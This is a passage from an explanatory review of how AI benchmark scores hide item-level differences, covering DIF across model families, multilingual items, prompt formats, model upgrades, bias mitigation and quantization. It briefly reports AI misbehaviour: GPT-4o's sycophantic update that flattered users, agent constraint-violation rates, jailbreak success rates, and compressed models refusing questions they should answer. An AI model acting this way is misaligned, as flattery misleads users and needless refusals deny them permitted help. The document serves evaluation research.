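Here $\eta_{im}$ is the part that the model's abilities predict, $b_i$ is the item's easiness, and $\delta_{if}$ is any further advantage or disadvantage for the family. An item's family DIF is the gap between the most and least favored families, $D_i = \max_f \delta_{if} - \min_f \delta_{if}$. The analysis then went as follows:

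1. Split the owners (the accounts that uploaded the models) into two halves, so that no account has models in both.
2. Estimate each item's family DIF from the models in one half.
3. Within each subject and level of difficulty, keep the 50% of items with the least family DIF. Reweight them so that every subject and level counts as much as before.
4. Score the models in the other half on these items, and compare their order with their order on the full benchmark.
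5. Swap the halves and repeat.

Splitting by owner ensures that an owner's models never help choose the items that score them.

The overall rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair, was between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order, but pairs whose full scores were within one percentage point of each other did so more often.

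| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on low-DIF half | Reversed on random half (median) | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

The random halves matter because dropping half of any test will reverse some close results, even if no item favors either model family. Suppose models A and B disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions, with A right on 103 of them and B on 97. A leads by 0.6 percentage points. On a random half of the test, A's expected lead is 3 questions, but the standard deviation is about 7, so B leads about 31% of the time.

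Zheng and Yang therefore drew 1,000 random halves of each benchmark, with the same number of items from each subject and difficulty level as the low-DIF half. A shorter test is enough to explain WinoGrande's 33.8%, which would look like strong evidence of family effects without this comparison. WinoGrande has 1,267 items, the fewest of the five benchmarks, so results from half of it are especially noisy. On the other four benchmarks, none of the random halves reversed as many pairs as the low-DIF half did.

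Some of the excess is unrelated to differences between families. Near-tied models from the same family but different owners also changed places more often on low-DIF items than on random halves, by 10.2 to 10.5 points in the same four benchmarks, so choosing low-DIF items evidently also changes the test in some more general way. The additional effect for pairs from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of family DIF on close rankings than the figures in the table.

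The size of the excess also depends on the statistical method. When Zheng and Yang adjusted for ability with a more conventional statistical model, the excess in the four benchmarks fell to between 7.5 and 23.1 points. When they matched the random halves on how well the items separate models, the excess was between 14.2 and 24.0 points.

No family gained on every benchmark, so there is no standard correction, such as taking a point off every Llama model. The new order is also no more accurate than the old one, since the low-DIF half is just a different mixture of questions, and Zheng and Yang don't offer it as a better test. A buyer who sees a Llama model half a point ahead of a Qwen model has learned little about which is better. For most purposes, the buyer can treat them as equal on that test and choose on price or on results for the relevant subject.

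### The same questions in eleven languages

Developers often make multilingual benchmarks by translating English ones, so researchers can check whether each question works the same way in every language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran 102 language models on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school math problems in 11 languages, and 103 on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. They fitted separate item response theory (IRT) models for each language and compared the results.

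The main measure of agreement was Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every language ranks the items in the same order. The table gives $W$ for each item property, using the simplest IRT model that includes that property.

| Item property | MGSM | Global MMLU, range over six subject areas |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.544 | 0.514–0.659 |
| Guessing (a weak model's chance of success) | 0.408 | 0.365–0.547 |
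| Discrimination | 0.185 | 0.134–0.319 |

These numbers are easier to read as correlations. With $L$ languages, the average rank correlation between two languages is

$$\bar r = \frac{L\,W - 1}{L - 1}.$$

For MGSM, that gives 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Unrelated orderings would give a $W$ of about $1/L$, or 0.09 for 11 languages, so the 0.185 for discrimination is not far above chance. An item that separates strong models from weak ones well in English may separate them poorly in Swahili. Estimation error is probably not the main reason, because separate halves of the models gave similar item properties within a language.

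The difficulty of questions correlated much more strongly between related languages (0.67 for English and Spanish) than between unrelated ones (0.19 for French and Telugu). Questions in science and medicine also kept their order of difficulty across languages better than questions in business, the humanities and social science, perhaps because they depend less on culture.

A language can be harder overall without any single item causing the difference. To find items whose difficulty shifts relative to the others, Dhar and colleagues put each language on the same difficulty scale as English, using as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. They then tested the remaining items one by one. They could not simply match models on ability, because a model may be good in English and poor in Swahili.

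On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the Global MMLU items were significantly easier or harder than in English, relative to the anchors. Swahili had the highest rate on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM, at 63%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. For the items with significant shifts, the change would be about 38 points.

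Some MGSM problems had almost the same difficulty rank in every language, with a standard deviation of about 3 places out of 250. Others had a standard deviation of 92, more than the roughly 72 that random ranks would give. Retranslating or removing the least stable problems could therefore help.

Model rankings still carried over fairly well across languages. Dhar and colleagues chose half of the items by their difficulty in one language, then used them to rank held-out models in another. The median correlation with the full test in the second language was 0.949 on MGSM and 0.877 on Global MMLU. A bad translation can leave the ranking unchanged because it makes the question harder for every model.

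This problem is more serious when someone compares one model's scores in two languages. If a model gets 80% in English and 70% in Swahili, the gap could come from the model's weaker Swahili, from translated questions that are harder or ambiguous, or from both. The anchor items can't separate these causes, because they adjust for any change that affects all items equally, including a uniformly poor translation.

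All the models were small by current standards, with fewer than 20 billion parameters. A small model that has little ability in Telugu may get a problem right or wrong by accident, so the difficulty order might be more stable for stronger models. Both benchmarks were translated from English, and questions originally written in each language could behave differently.

### Prompt formats as groups

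An evaluator also chooses how to present each question, such as the order of the answer options. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation at the University of Washington, treats each combination of these choices as a group, as an analysis of a school test might treat boys and girls. If the format makes no difference, a model should have the same chance of answering a question correctly in every group.

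Ordinary differential item functioning (DIF) methods don't suit prompt comparisons well because they compare only a few groups, while prompt choices combine into thousands of variants, and because a change of format can affect both question difficulty and the model's ability to answer. The dissertation's method, PrismEval, first estimates the overall effect of each prompt feature, then looks for items that shift more than those effects predict.

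PrismEval tested five open-weight models across 6,005 prompt configurations and found that scores depended strongly on the prompt, with some models more sensitive than others. Only a small set of tasks had unusual shifts of their own, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. Deleting a few bad items would therefore not make the scores independent of format. Comparing two models in a single format may also favor the model that the format happens to suit, and because models differ in sensitivity, adding the same correction to both scores won't fix that.

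Prompt effects can exceed the effect that a test is supposed to detect. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models and told them to answer as one of five personas. They wrote five equivalent versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the symbols for the answer options. They measured how far each change moved the distribution of answers along the scale.

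In most models, rewording the instruction or changing the option symbols affected the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For a substantial share of items, these changes, which should not have mattered, together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did. The effect may be smaller on a math test, which, unlike a questionnaire, has correct answers. But safety evaluators face a similar problem because an operator's system prompt will differ from the benchmark's.

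### Students and chatbots on the same exam

DIF methods can also compare people with machines. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) used them in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* to help teachers find exam questions that are especially easy or hard for chatbots. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 high school students and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times.

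On the chemistry test, the average scores were close, at about 76% for the chatbots and 71% for the students, but the scores on individual questions were not. On question 6, which involves an incomplete diagram of a solution, 92% of students but only 48% of chatbot runs were correct. On question 16, which follows a solution through several changes of concentration, 43% of students and 92% of chatbot runs were correct. A teacher could not tell from the averages which questions a chatbot could answer for a student.

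Zeinfeld and colleagues tested for DIF using the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 entrance exam questions. Logistic regression, which they combined with a minimum effect size, flagged 10 in each set. The two methods gave opposite directions for all 20 questions that both flagged, and the raw scores fit the directions from logistic regression. On question 6, for example, the Mantel-Haenszel result favors the chatbots, even though they scored 44 points lower than students with a similar average. The direction labels for the Mantel-Haenszel test are probably reversed.

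Zeinfeld and colleagues tested how often the methods raise false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students and repeating the analysis 50 times. Any flag in these placebo runs was a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged no questions on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry questions in more than 10% of runs. Success on those three was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, so the final method excludes questions of that kind.

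The Mantel-Haenszel test raised false alarms on many more questions, at rates of up to about 10%, and Zeinfeld and colleagues recommend against using it alone. Still, a 10% rate would produce about two false alarms on a 22-question test, too few to explain 17 flags.

But the placebo runs may make both methods look more reliable than they are. The 120 chatbot runs came from only six chatbots, whereas a random sample of 60 students contains 60 different people. If one chatbot misreads a diagram, it may do so in all 20 of its runs, and the test counts these as 20 separate failures. If runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.5, the approximation used earlier for related models reduces the 120 runs to about 11 independent ones. A flagged question could reflect a habit of one or two chatbots, in which case a teacher would learn little from it about other chatbots.

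### What a flagged item means

Nearly all of these studies found items that work differently for different groups. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the scores invalid.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that measurement invariance between models cannot be assumed, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. Their example is MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will raise its MMLU score, but it would be absurd to say that this raises its general intelligence.

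Unequal subject weights make the example worse, because a small gain in a large subject can hide a large loss in a small one. Of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 12.6% cover law and 2.2% cover chemistry. If a model gained 10 points on law and lost 50 on chemistry, the law gain would add about 1.3 points to its overall score and the chemistry loss would subtract about 1.1, so its total would still rise. The law questions would then show differential item functioning (DIF) in this model's favor.

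This argument from first principles shows that invariance can fail between models, but not how often it does. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tests invariance directly. Four models answered a 44-item personality questionnaire as simulated people, based on the same demographic descriptions. For each pair of models, between 16 and 22 items had significantly different loadings, which measure how strongly an answer tracks the underlying trait. Metric invariance therefore failed for every pair on this questionnaire.

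The main reply is that DIF may reveal a real ability that the analysis left out, as with the geometry questions in Zieky's example. Suppose success on an item depends on two abilities, such as general reasoning $\theta_1$ and legal knowledge $\theta_2$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - b.$$

If an analyst matches two families on $\theta_1$ alone and one is better at law by an average of $\Delta$, their log-odds of a correct answer differ by $a_2\Delta$ on average, and the item shows DIF. With $a_2 = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the family that is better at law has a 62% chance of answering correctly when the other has a 50% chance. Matching on both abilities removes the difference. On this view, the law question is sound, and the family that does better on it knows more law.

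Both sides can be right about the same item because they are assessing different claims. Extra legal training distorts an MMLU score presented as a measure of general intelligence, but it is a legitimate way to raise a score presented as the share of these 14,042 questions that a model gets right. Sühr and colleagues accept that leaderboards are useful for comparing models and encouraging progress, and object only to treating the scores as measurements of a trait. They also grant that models often keep their rankings on recreated versions of a test, but cite evidence that this requires models trained on the same data, and models from different families are trained on different data.

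The HarmBench results give the reply some support, since nearly all the DIF flags disappeared once Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each type of request. Zheng and Yang's results support it less. Family DIF remained after they adjusted for between 8 and 128 dimensions of ability, depending on the benchmark. The pattern also repeated across the two halves of owners. Of the 20% of items with the most DIF in one half, 31.5% to 38.5% were also in the top 20% in the other, compared with 20% by chance. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their dimensions could still have missed some relevant ability.

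To test whether the leftover DIF came from a recognizable subject or skill, Zheng and Yang paired each of 50 stable high-DIF items from each benchmark with a similar item that had not been flagged. Two language models then labeled the content of all the items without being told which ones had been flagged. None of the ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a question involves space or time, reliably distinguished the two sets.

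The chemistry experts in Zeinfeld and colleagues' study attributed the chatbots' failures to diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations, and their successes to rule-based reasoning. But they knew which group each question favored before they explained it, and they did not examine unflagged questions, some of which might also have diagrams or subtle wording. The explanations are plausible and match other research on chatbots, but the blinded comparison is a much stricter test.

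Nobody has yet shown why particular items favor particular families. Memorized questions, familiar answer formats and differences in training data could all contribute. Experiments could separate some of these causes, because researchers can change a model in ways they can't change a student. Sühr and colleagues point to work in which researchers fine-tune models on the test task before comparing them, so that all the models have had similar preparation. If family DIF disappeared after this fine-tuning, unequal preparation would be the likely cause.

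### Thousands of models from a few families

All these analyses estimate item properties from a sample of models, and the sample is often small. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the common estimation methods on simulated data, for which they knew the true values, in 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks. Older methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

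Small samples of models and clustered scores are both common. Stewart and colleagues had few models for their differential item functioning (DIF) tests, and the six chatbots in the exam study fell into two clusters, in which the newer versions scored far higher than the older ones.

Public leaderboards provide large samples of models, but many of those models are related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and Zheng and Yang began with up to 5,000 per benchmark. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the models on that leaderboard derive from very few pretrained ones. If a base model memorized a question during pretraining, 40 models fine-tuned from it may all answer it correctly. A standard significance test then treats that one instance of memorization as 40 independent pieces of evidence that the question favors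 the family.

Extra fine-tuned models help only up to a limit. By the same approximation as before, with $F$ families and a correlation of $\rho$ within families, the effective sample size approaches $F/\rho$ as the families grow. With five families and a correlation of 0.5, even a million models would count as no more than ten independent ones.

Models from different developers can behave alike too. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on whether software packages were relevant to cryptography. If their votes had been independent, the number of "yes" votes per package would have had a variance of about 0.38. The actual variance was 1.17, about three times as large, because the models tended to agree. The five votes carried about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

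Test items come in clusters as well, for example when an evaluator writes ten variations of one harmful request. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of prompts falls by almost half with ten prompts per cluster and by about 70% with 25. A DIF study of such a benchmark may therefore have fewer independent models and fewer independent items than it appears.

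To guard against dependence between models, Zheng and Yang used at most five models per owner from each family when estimating DIF, and only one when comparing rankings. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one family at a time. The excess reversals remained in the same four benchmarks each time, so no single family was responsible for them. But different owners can fine-tune the same base model, so agreement between the two halves of owners may partly reflect shared base models. The agreement is good evidence that certain questions suit existing Llama or Qwen models, but much weaker evidence about a new family or about closed models such as GPT and Claude, which were not among the five families.

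## Before-and-after experiments: what an improved average hides

When models from two families perform differently on an item, researchers cannot easily tell whether the item or the models' training is responsible. They can avoid much of this problem by running the same items on one model before and after a change, such as a vendor's upgrade, extra training or compression, and comparing the two results for each item.

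Let $p_i$ be the old version's chance of getting item $i$ right, and $q_i$ the new version's. The average change over $n$ items is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (q_i - p_i) = G - L,$$

where $G$ is the sum of all the gains divided by $n$, and $L$ is the sum of all the losses divided by $n$. Simpson's paradox cannot arise, because both versions answer the same items with the same weights. But a rise of 2 points could come from a $G$ of 2 and no losses, or from a $G$ of 12 and an $L$ of 10. Two average scores give only the difference. To learn $G$ and $L$ separately, an evaluator needs both versions' results on each item.

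### Three upgrades of a commercial model

Companies that build on a commercial model have to switch when the vendor retires it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured what such a switch changes among GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 500 questions from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), 100 from the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions. Each model answered every item 50 times, and only the model's name changed between runs.

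A model that usually gets a question right will still get it wrong in some runs, so Xu and Wu needed a rule for telling a real change from luck:

1. For each item, compare the two models' counts of correct answers with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both models had the same chance of success.
2. Tighten the cutoff to allow for testing hundreds of items at once, so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged items are false alarms.
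3. Count the change as reliable only if it is also at least 20 percentage points.

For the step from GPT-5.4 to 5.5 on SuperGPQA, the tightened cutoff is a probability of about 0.007. An item that goes from 30 to 40 correct answers out of 50 doesn't meet it, because luck alone would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, but an item that goes from 30 to 44 does. Xu and Wu call an item practically equivalent if its 95% confidence interval rules out a change of 20 points in either direction, and inconclusive if it meets neither this condition nor the cutoff.

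| Upgrade | Benchmark | Average change, in points | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Practically equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
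| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

All three benchmark averages rose from GPT-5.4 to 5.5, but scores got reliably worse on 25 of the 500 SuperGPQA questions and better on 41. From 5.5 to Sol, two averages fell, though scores on some items in both benchmarks improved. In each upgrade, scores on most items barely changed. Some scores changed in one step and reverted in the next, which is why switching directly from 5.4 to Sol changed scores on only 15% of the Omni-MATH items, while each of the two smaller steps changed about a quarter.

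As a check, Xu and Wu pooled each item's 100 answers from two models, relabeled them at random and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these runs, no item in the benchmark counted as changed, so the method rarely finds changes when no item has changed. When many items really have changed, the 5% limit still allows some false alarms, perhaps 20 among the 457 changes behind the table, but that is too few to explain the losses.

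Sol's losses on IFBench depend on what counts as a failure. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below under looser scoring that doesn't penalize surface formatting. A company whose software parses the model's output would see a decline, while one whose customers read the replies might not.

The shares in the table are probably too high for benchmarks in general. Xu and Wu screened eleven benchmarks and chose ones with many questions that the models got right only some of the time. An upgrade can't change much on a test that the models nearly always pass or fail. On MMLU-Pro, which they rejected, the models had mixed results on only 2 of 30 sampled questions.

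### Why one answer per item is not enough

Developers often run a benchmark once per model and count the answers that flipped. Xu and Wu simulated this by drawing one of the 50 answers at random for each model and item. Across the nine comparisons, 175 items flipped from right to wrong, but only 87 of these had reliably got worse. The single draws also missed 115 of the 202 items that had reliably got worse. For 105 of those missed, the two answers were both right or both wrong, and the other 10 seemed to improve.

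An earlier study used a tool from clinical psychology, where therapists need to know whether one patient has improved by more than the imprecision of the questionnaire. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied this reliable change index to 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with ten answers per question. The index is

$$\text{RCI}_i = \frac{q_i - p_i}{S_{\text{diff}}},$$

where $S_{\text{diff}}$ is the typical error in the difference between two measurements. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change. Between Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points, 15.3% of the questions got reliably better and 12.7% got reliably worse. The newer model improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law. In a second pair, Llama 3 and 3.1, the losing subject was physics.

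Some losses among the easiest questions are to be expected, because a question that the old model always got right can only stay the same or get worse. Cacioli reports that Llama's losses exceeded a chance level of 229 questions, while Qwen's fell below its chance level of 299. Those levels are almost exactly what coin tosses would give if they decided the direction of 426 and 560 changes, so the comparison seems to test whether gains outnumber losses and gives little evidence about whether the changes are real. The paper gives two totals for the changed Llama questions, 426 and 591. The size of the changes is better evidence that they are real. Among Qwen's reliably changed questions, the median shift was 90 percentage points, far more than ten noisy answers could produce by luck.

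### Upgrades that improve nearly everything

Gains can far outnumber losses. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) tests the safety of coding agents on combinations of a task and the software that runs the agent. Qwen3.8-27B avoided any compromise in four runs on each of 310 combinations where its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B, had been vulnerable, and the opposite happened on only five. For Claude Opus 4.8 compared with 4.6, the counts were 227 and seven. Four runs are too few to prove that any one combination is now safe, but noise alone would not produce such lopsided counts, so the average gives a fair picture of both upgrades.

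Other safety tests have found much less consistent progress. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine models with their successors on the same scenarios. The average misconduct rate fell in five cases and rose in four, with clear increases for Grok (22.8 points) and GPT (14.9 points).

An average that gets worse can also hide an improvement. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that attacks had an 8-point higher success rate overall on a newer generation of GPT models. The rate rose by 18 points for prompts that included images but fell by 4 for text-only prompts, so an operator of a text-only service would have had reason to welcome the upgrade.

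### Training against one bias

Vendors decide what changes in an upgrade, but researchers who train a model themselves can choose one change and look for side effects. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the correct answers to 3,847 gender questions from the bias benchmark BBQ. It then tested them on all nine attributes that BBQ covers, including age, religion and disability.

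Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous. In one example, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to name the good teacher. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include the missing facts, such as the female teacher's bad reviews.

After training, pooled accuracy rose for every attribute in every model. The table shows five cases in which accuracy on ambiguous questions nevertheless fell significantly.

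| Model and attribute | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, physical appearance | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama, physical appearance | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen, physical appearance | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |
| Llama, sexual orientation | −5.6 | +12.6 | +3.6 |
| Llama, disability | −4.0 | +9.1 | +2.6 |

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* calls this Simpson's paradox, but it is masking, because accuracy on clear questions rose every time. Since each kind makes up half the test, the pooled change is simply the midpoint of the other two. For Llama and physical appearance, that is half of −14.3 plus half of 20.3, or 3.0. (Mistral's figure is about half a point off the midpoint because the analysis left out replies in the wrong format, and the model gave fewer of those after training.)

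The losses appear only when the results are split by both context and attribute. Splitting by context alone would have hidden them, because accuracy on ambiguous questions, averaged over all the attributes, rose by about 3 to 4 points in each model.

Physical appearance is the only attribute that got significantly worse in all three models. For disability, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose in Mistral and Qwen. For sexual orientation, the paper lists a fall of 2.1 points in Qwen, but its other tables imply a fall of about 0.2 points, or one question out of 432.

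A fall in accuracy on ambiguous questions means the model named a person more often when it should have said that nobody can tell. The person it named wasn't necessarily the one the stereotype suggests, so the fall is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. The study also had no comparison model trained on questions unrelated to gender. Practice with BBQ's format might have produced some of the same side effects.

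Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found similar side effects with different methods. They applied four techniques for reducing bias to ten models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and measured stereotypes about race, gender, religion and profession. Reducing one bias often increased another or made the model less coherent. Their test set had 976 items on race but only 78 on religion, so a change in religious bias would have barely moved an average over all items.

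### Compressed models

Quantization compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits, so it can run on cheaper hardware. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 compressed models with their ten originals on 13 bias datasets. Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of responses flipped on two of the datasets, one of them BBQ, and 21% flipped on a dataset of conversations.

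The changes also differed between groups of people. Across all the compressed models, biased responses became 1.1 points less common for short people and 1.6 points more common for men. In the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3 and +7 points. The most extreme figures, −14.1 and +18.6, come from two different models, although the paper presents them as a range within a single model.

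A flipped response can exaggerate how much the model changed. Hua and colleagues took each model's most probable answer, so a drop from 51% to 49% in the probability of the biased option counts as a full flip. This fits their finding that uncertain responses flipped 10% to 20% of the time and confident ones under 2% on most datasets. The flips in the conversation dataset also depend on a judge model that overcounts changes on some datasets. Still, users see the flipped answer however small the shift. 8-bit compression is preferable to 4-bit because it caused far fewer significant changes in bias scores.

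A model's bias score can also improve after compression because the model answers fewer questions. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) found fewer biased responses in 26 of 50 compressed models, but 20 of those 26 also declined more questions that they should have answered. In one small model, biased responses fell by 15 points and unnecessary refusals rose by 16.

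### Irrelevant text before the question

A model's answers can change even when the model doesn't. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The words contained no useful information, so a reliable model should have answered as before. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it.

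If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, their measure of instability is the average size of the change in either direction:

$$I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i| = G + L.$$

Together with the average change, $G - L$, this gives both the gains and the losses. Zhang and colleagues also report the average loss on the worst-affected 10% of questions. Random variation inflates both measures, so they estimate how large each would be if the extra text had no effect and subtract that amount.

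| Model | Benchmark | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Mistral gained about 4 points and lost about 7. Gemini's results changed even more overall, but most of the changes were gains.

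An evaluator can't solve this by deleting the fragile questions, because different models have different fragile questions. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy was 0.00. A model's uncertainty about a question partly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

Ordinary web pages and earlier questions and answers, which are less artificial than made-up words, also caused instability in GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering helped. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to work step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 points to 6.4. More reasoning did not always help further, and GPT-5.4 still had some large losses at its highest reasoning setting.

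### A leak that helps one subgroup and hurts another

Added text can also contain information that the model should not have. *The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict the next act in a conversation, such as a question or a confirmation. Evaluators often show the model a few solved examples first. If one of these is the previous turn of the same conversation, its label leaks into the test. A model that copies this label will be right only when the speaker continues with the same act.

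If continuations make up a share $\pi$ of the test, and the leak changes accuracy by $\Delta_C$ on continuations and $\Delta_T$ on transitions, the average changes by

$$\Delta = \pi\,\Delta_C + (1-\pi)\,\Delta_T.$$

Copying makes $\Delta_C$ positive and $\Delta_T$ negative, so the average can rise or fall. In AMI, a set of meeting transcripts, 23.2% of turns were continuations, so the average rises only if the gain on continuations is more than 3.3 times the loss on transitions. In SGD, a set of task-oriented dialogues, 13.5% of turns were continuations, so the gain has to be more than 6.4 times the loss.

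Amini and colleagues added the leak to clean datasets and tested two 7-billion-parameter models with and without it. On AMI, the leak raised overall accuracy by 3.6 points for Qwen and 2.0 for Mistral. On SGD, accuracy fell by 3.8 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Qwen, though Qwen's drop could be due to chance. Qwen's higher accuracy on AMI hid an increase in one kind of error. In the first of two samples, the model wrongly repeated the previous act on 34% of transitions, up from 10% without the leak. A developer who expects leaks to raise scores would also have missed the leak on SGD, where scores fell.

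The strongest causal evidence comes from a simpler word-based classifier, for which the previous turn was randomly included in or left out of the training data. Its scores rose on continuations and fell on transitions in all three datasets that Amini and colleagues used. They detected no effect with RoBERTa, a larger language model, but that result was inconclusive. The two 7-billion-parameter models also did poorly on the AMI task. With examples, they got at most 16% of the turns right, while repeating the previous act would have scored 23%. Better models might rely less on the leaked label.

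### From a changed answer to its cause and its harm

Scores for GPT-5.5 alone could not have shown that the model had become worse at 25 SuperGPQA questions. Testing both versions reveals the decline, but its cause is harder to establish. In the experiments with irrelevant text and leaked labels, the researchers changed only one thing. An upgrade combines many changes, and Xu and Wu had no way to separate them. Most of the training and compression experiments also used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, for which the share of answers that change may be different.

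None of these experiments measured harm to users, and a model can get worse in a way that no test item covers. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well on the company's benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. Item-level results from the existing tests would probably not have prevented the release, because none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy.

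## Scores broken down by harm category, user group and access route

An evaluator who has no older version of a model to compare can still look for weaknesses by splitting the model's results by type of harm, topic, who is asking or how people reach the model. This takes little extra work because the responses already exist. But the groups usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap between them is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would provide. Some groups also have only a few dozen prompts.

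### Best and worst categories

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (*aiXamine*, 2026) ran 121 models through 46 English-language tests grouped into nine areas. Most of the tests sort their prompts into categories, such as types of harm or styles of attack. For each model and test, they subtracted the lowest category score from the highest, then averaged these gaps within each area.

| Area | What a high score means | Average gap, in points |
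|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness | Refuses harmful requests disguised by an attack | 47.0 |
| Over-refusal | Answers harmless requests | 41.1 |
| Adversarial robustness | Copes with misleading changes to a text | 35.8 |
| Hallucination | Sticks to the facts | 28.1 |
| Privacy | Protects personal data | 23.9 |
| Fairness and bias | Treats groups of people alike | 18.4 |
| Code security | Writes code without known weaknesses | 17.3 |
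| Safety alignment | Responds safely to harmful prompts | 16.8 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Copes with unusual writing styles | 13.6 |

The model listed as Grok 3, which was actually the smaller Grok 3 Mini, averaged 94.0 across nine safety alignment tests. On one of them, WildGuard, it scored above 90 in two harm categories and below 70 in the other three. WildGuard has 754 prompts, about 150 in each category, so luck is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 points.

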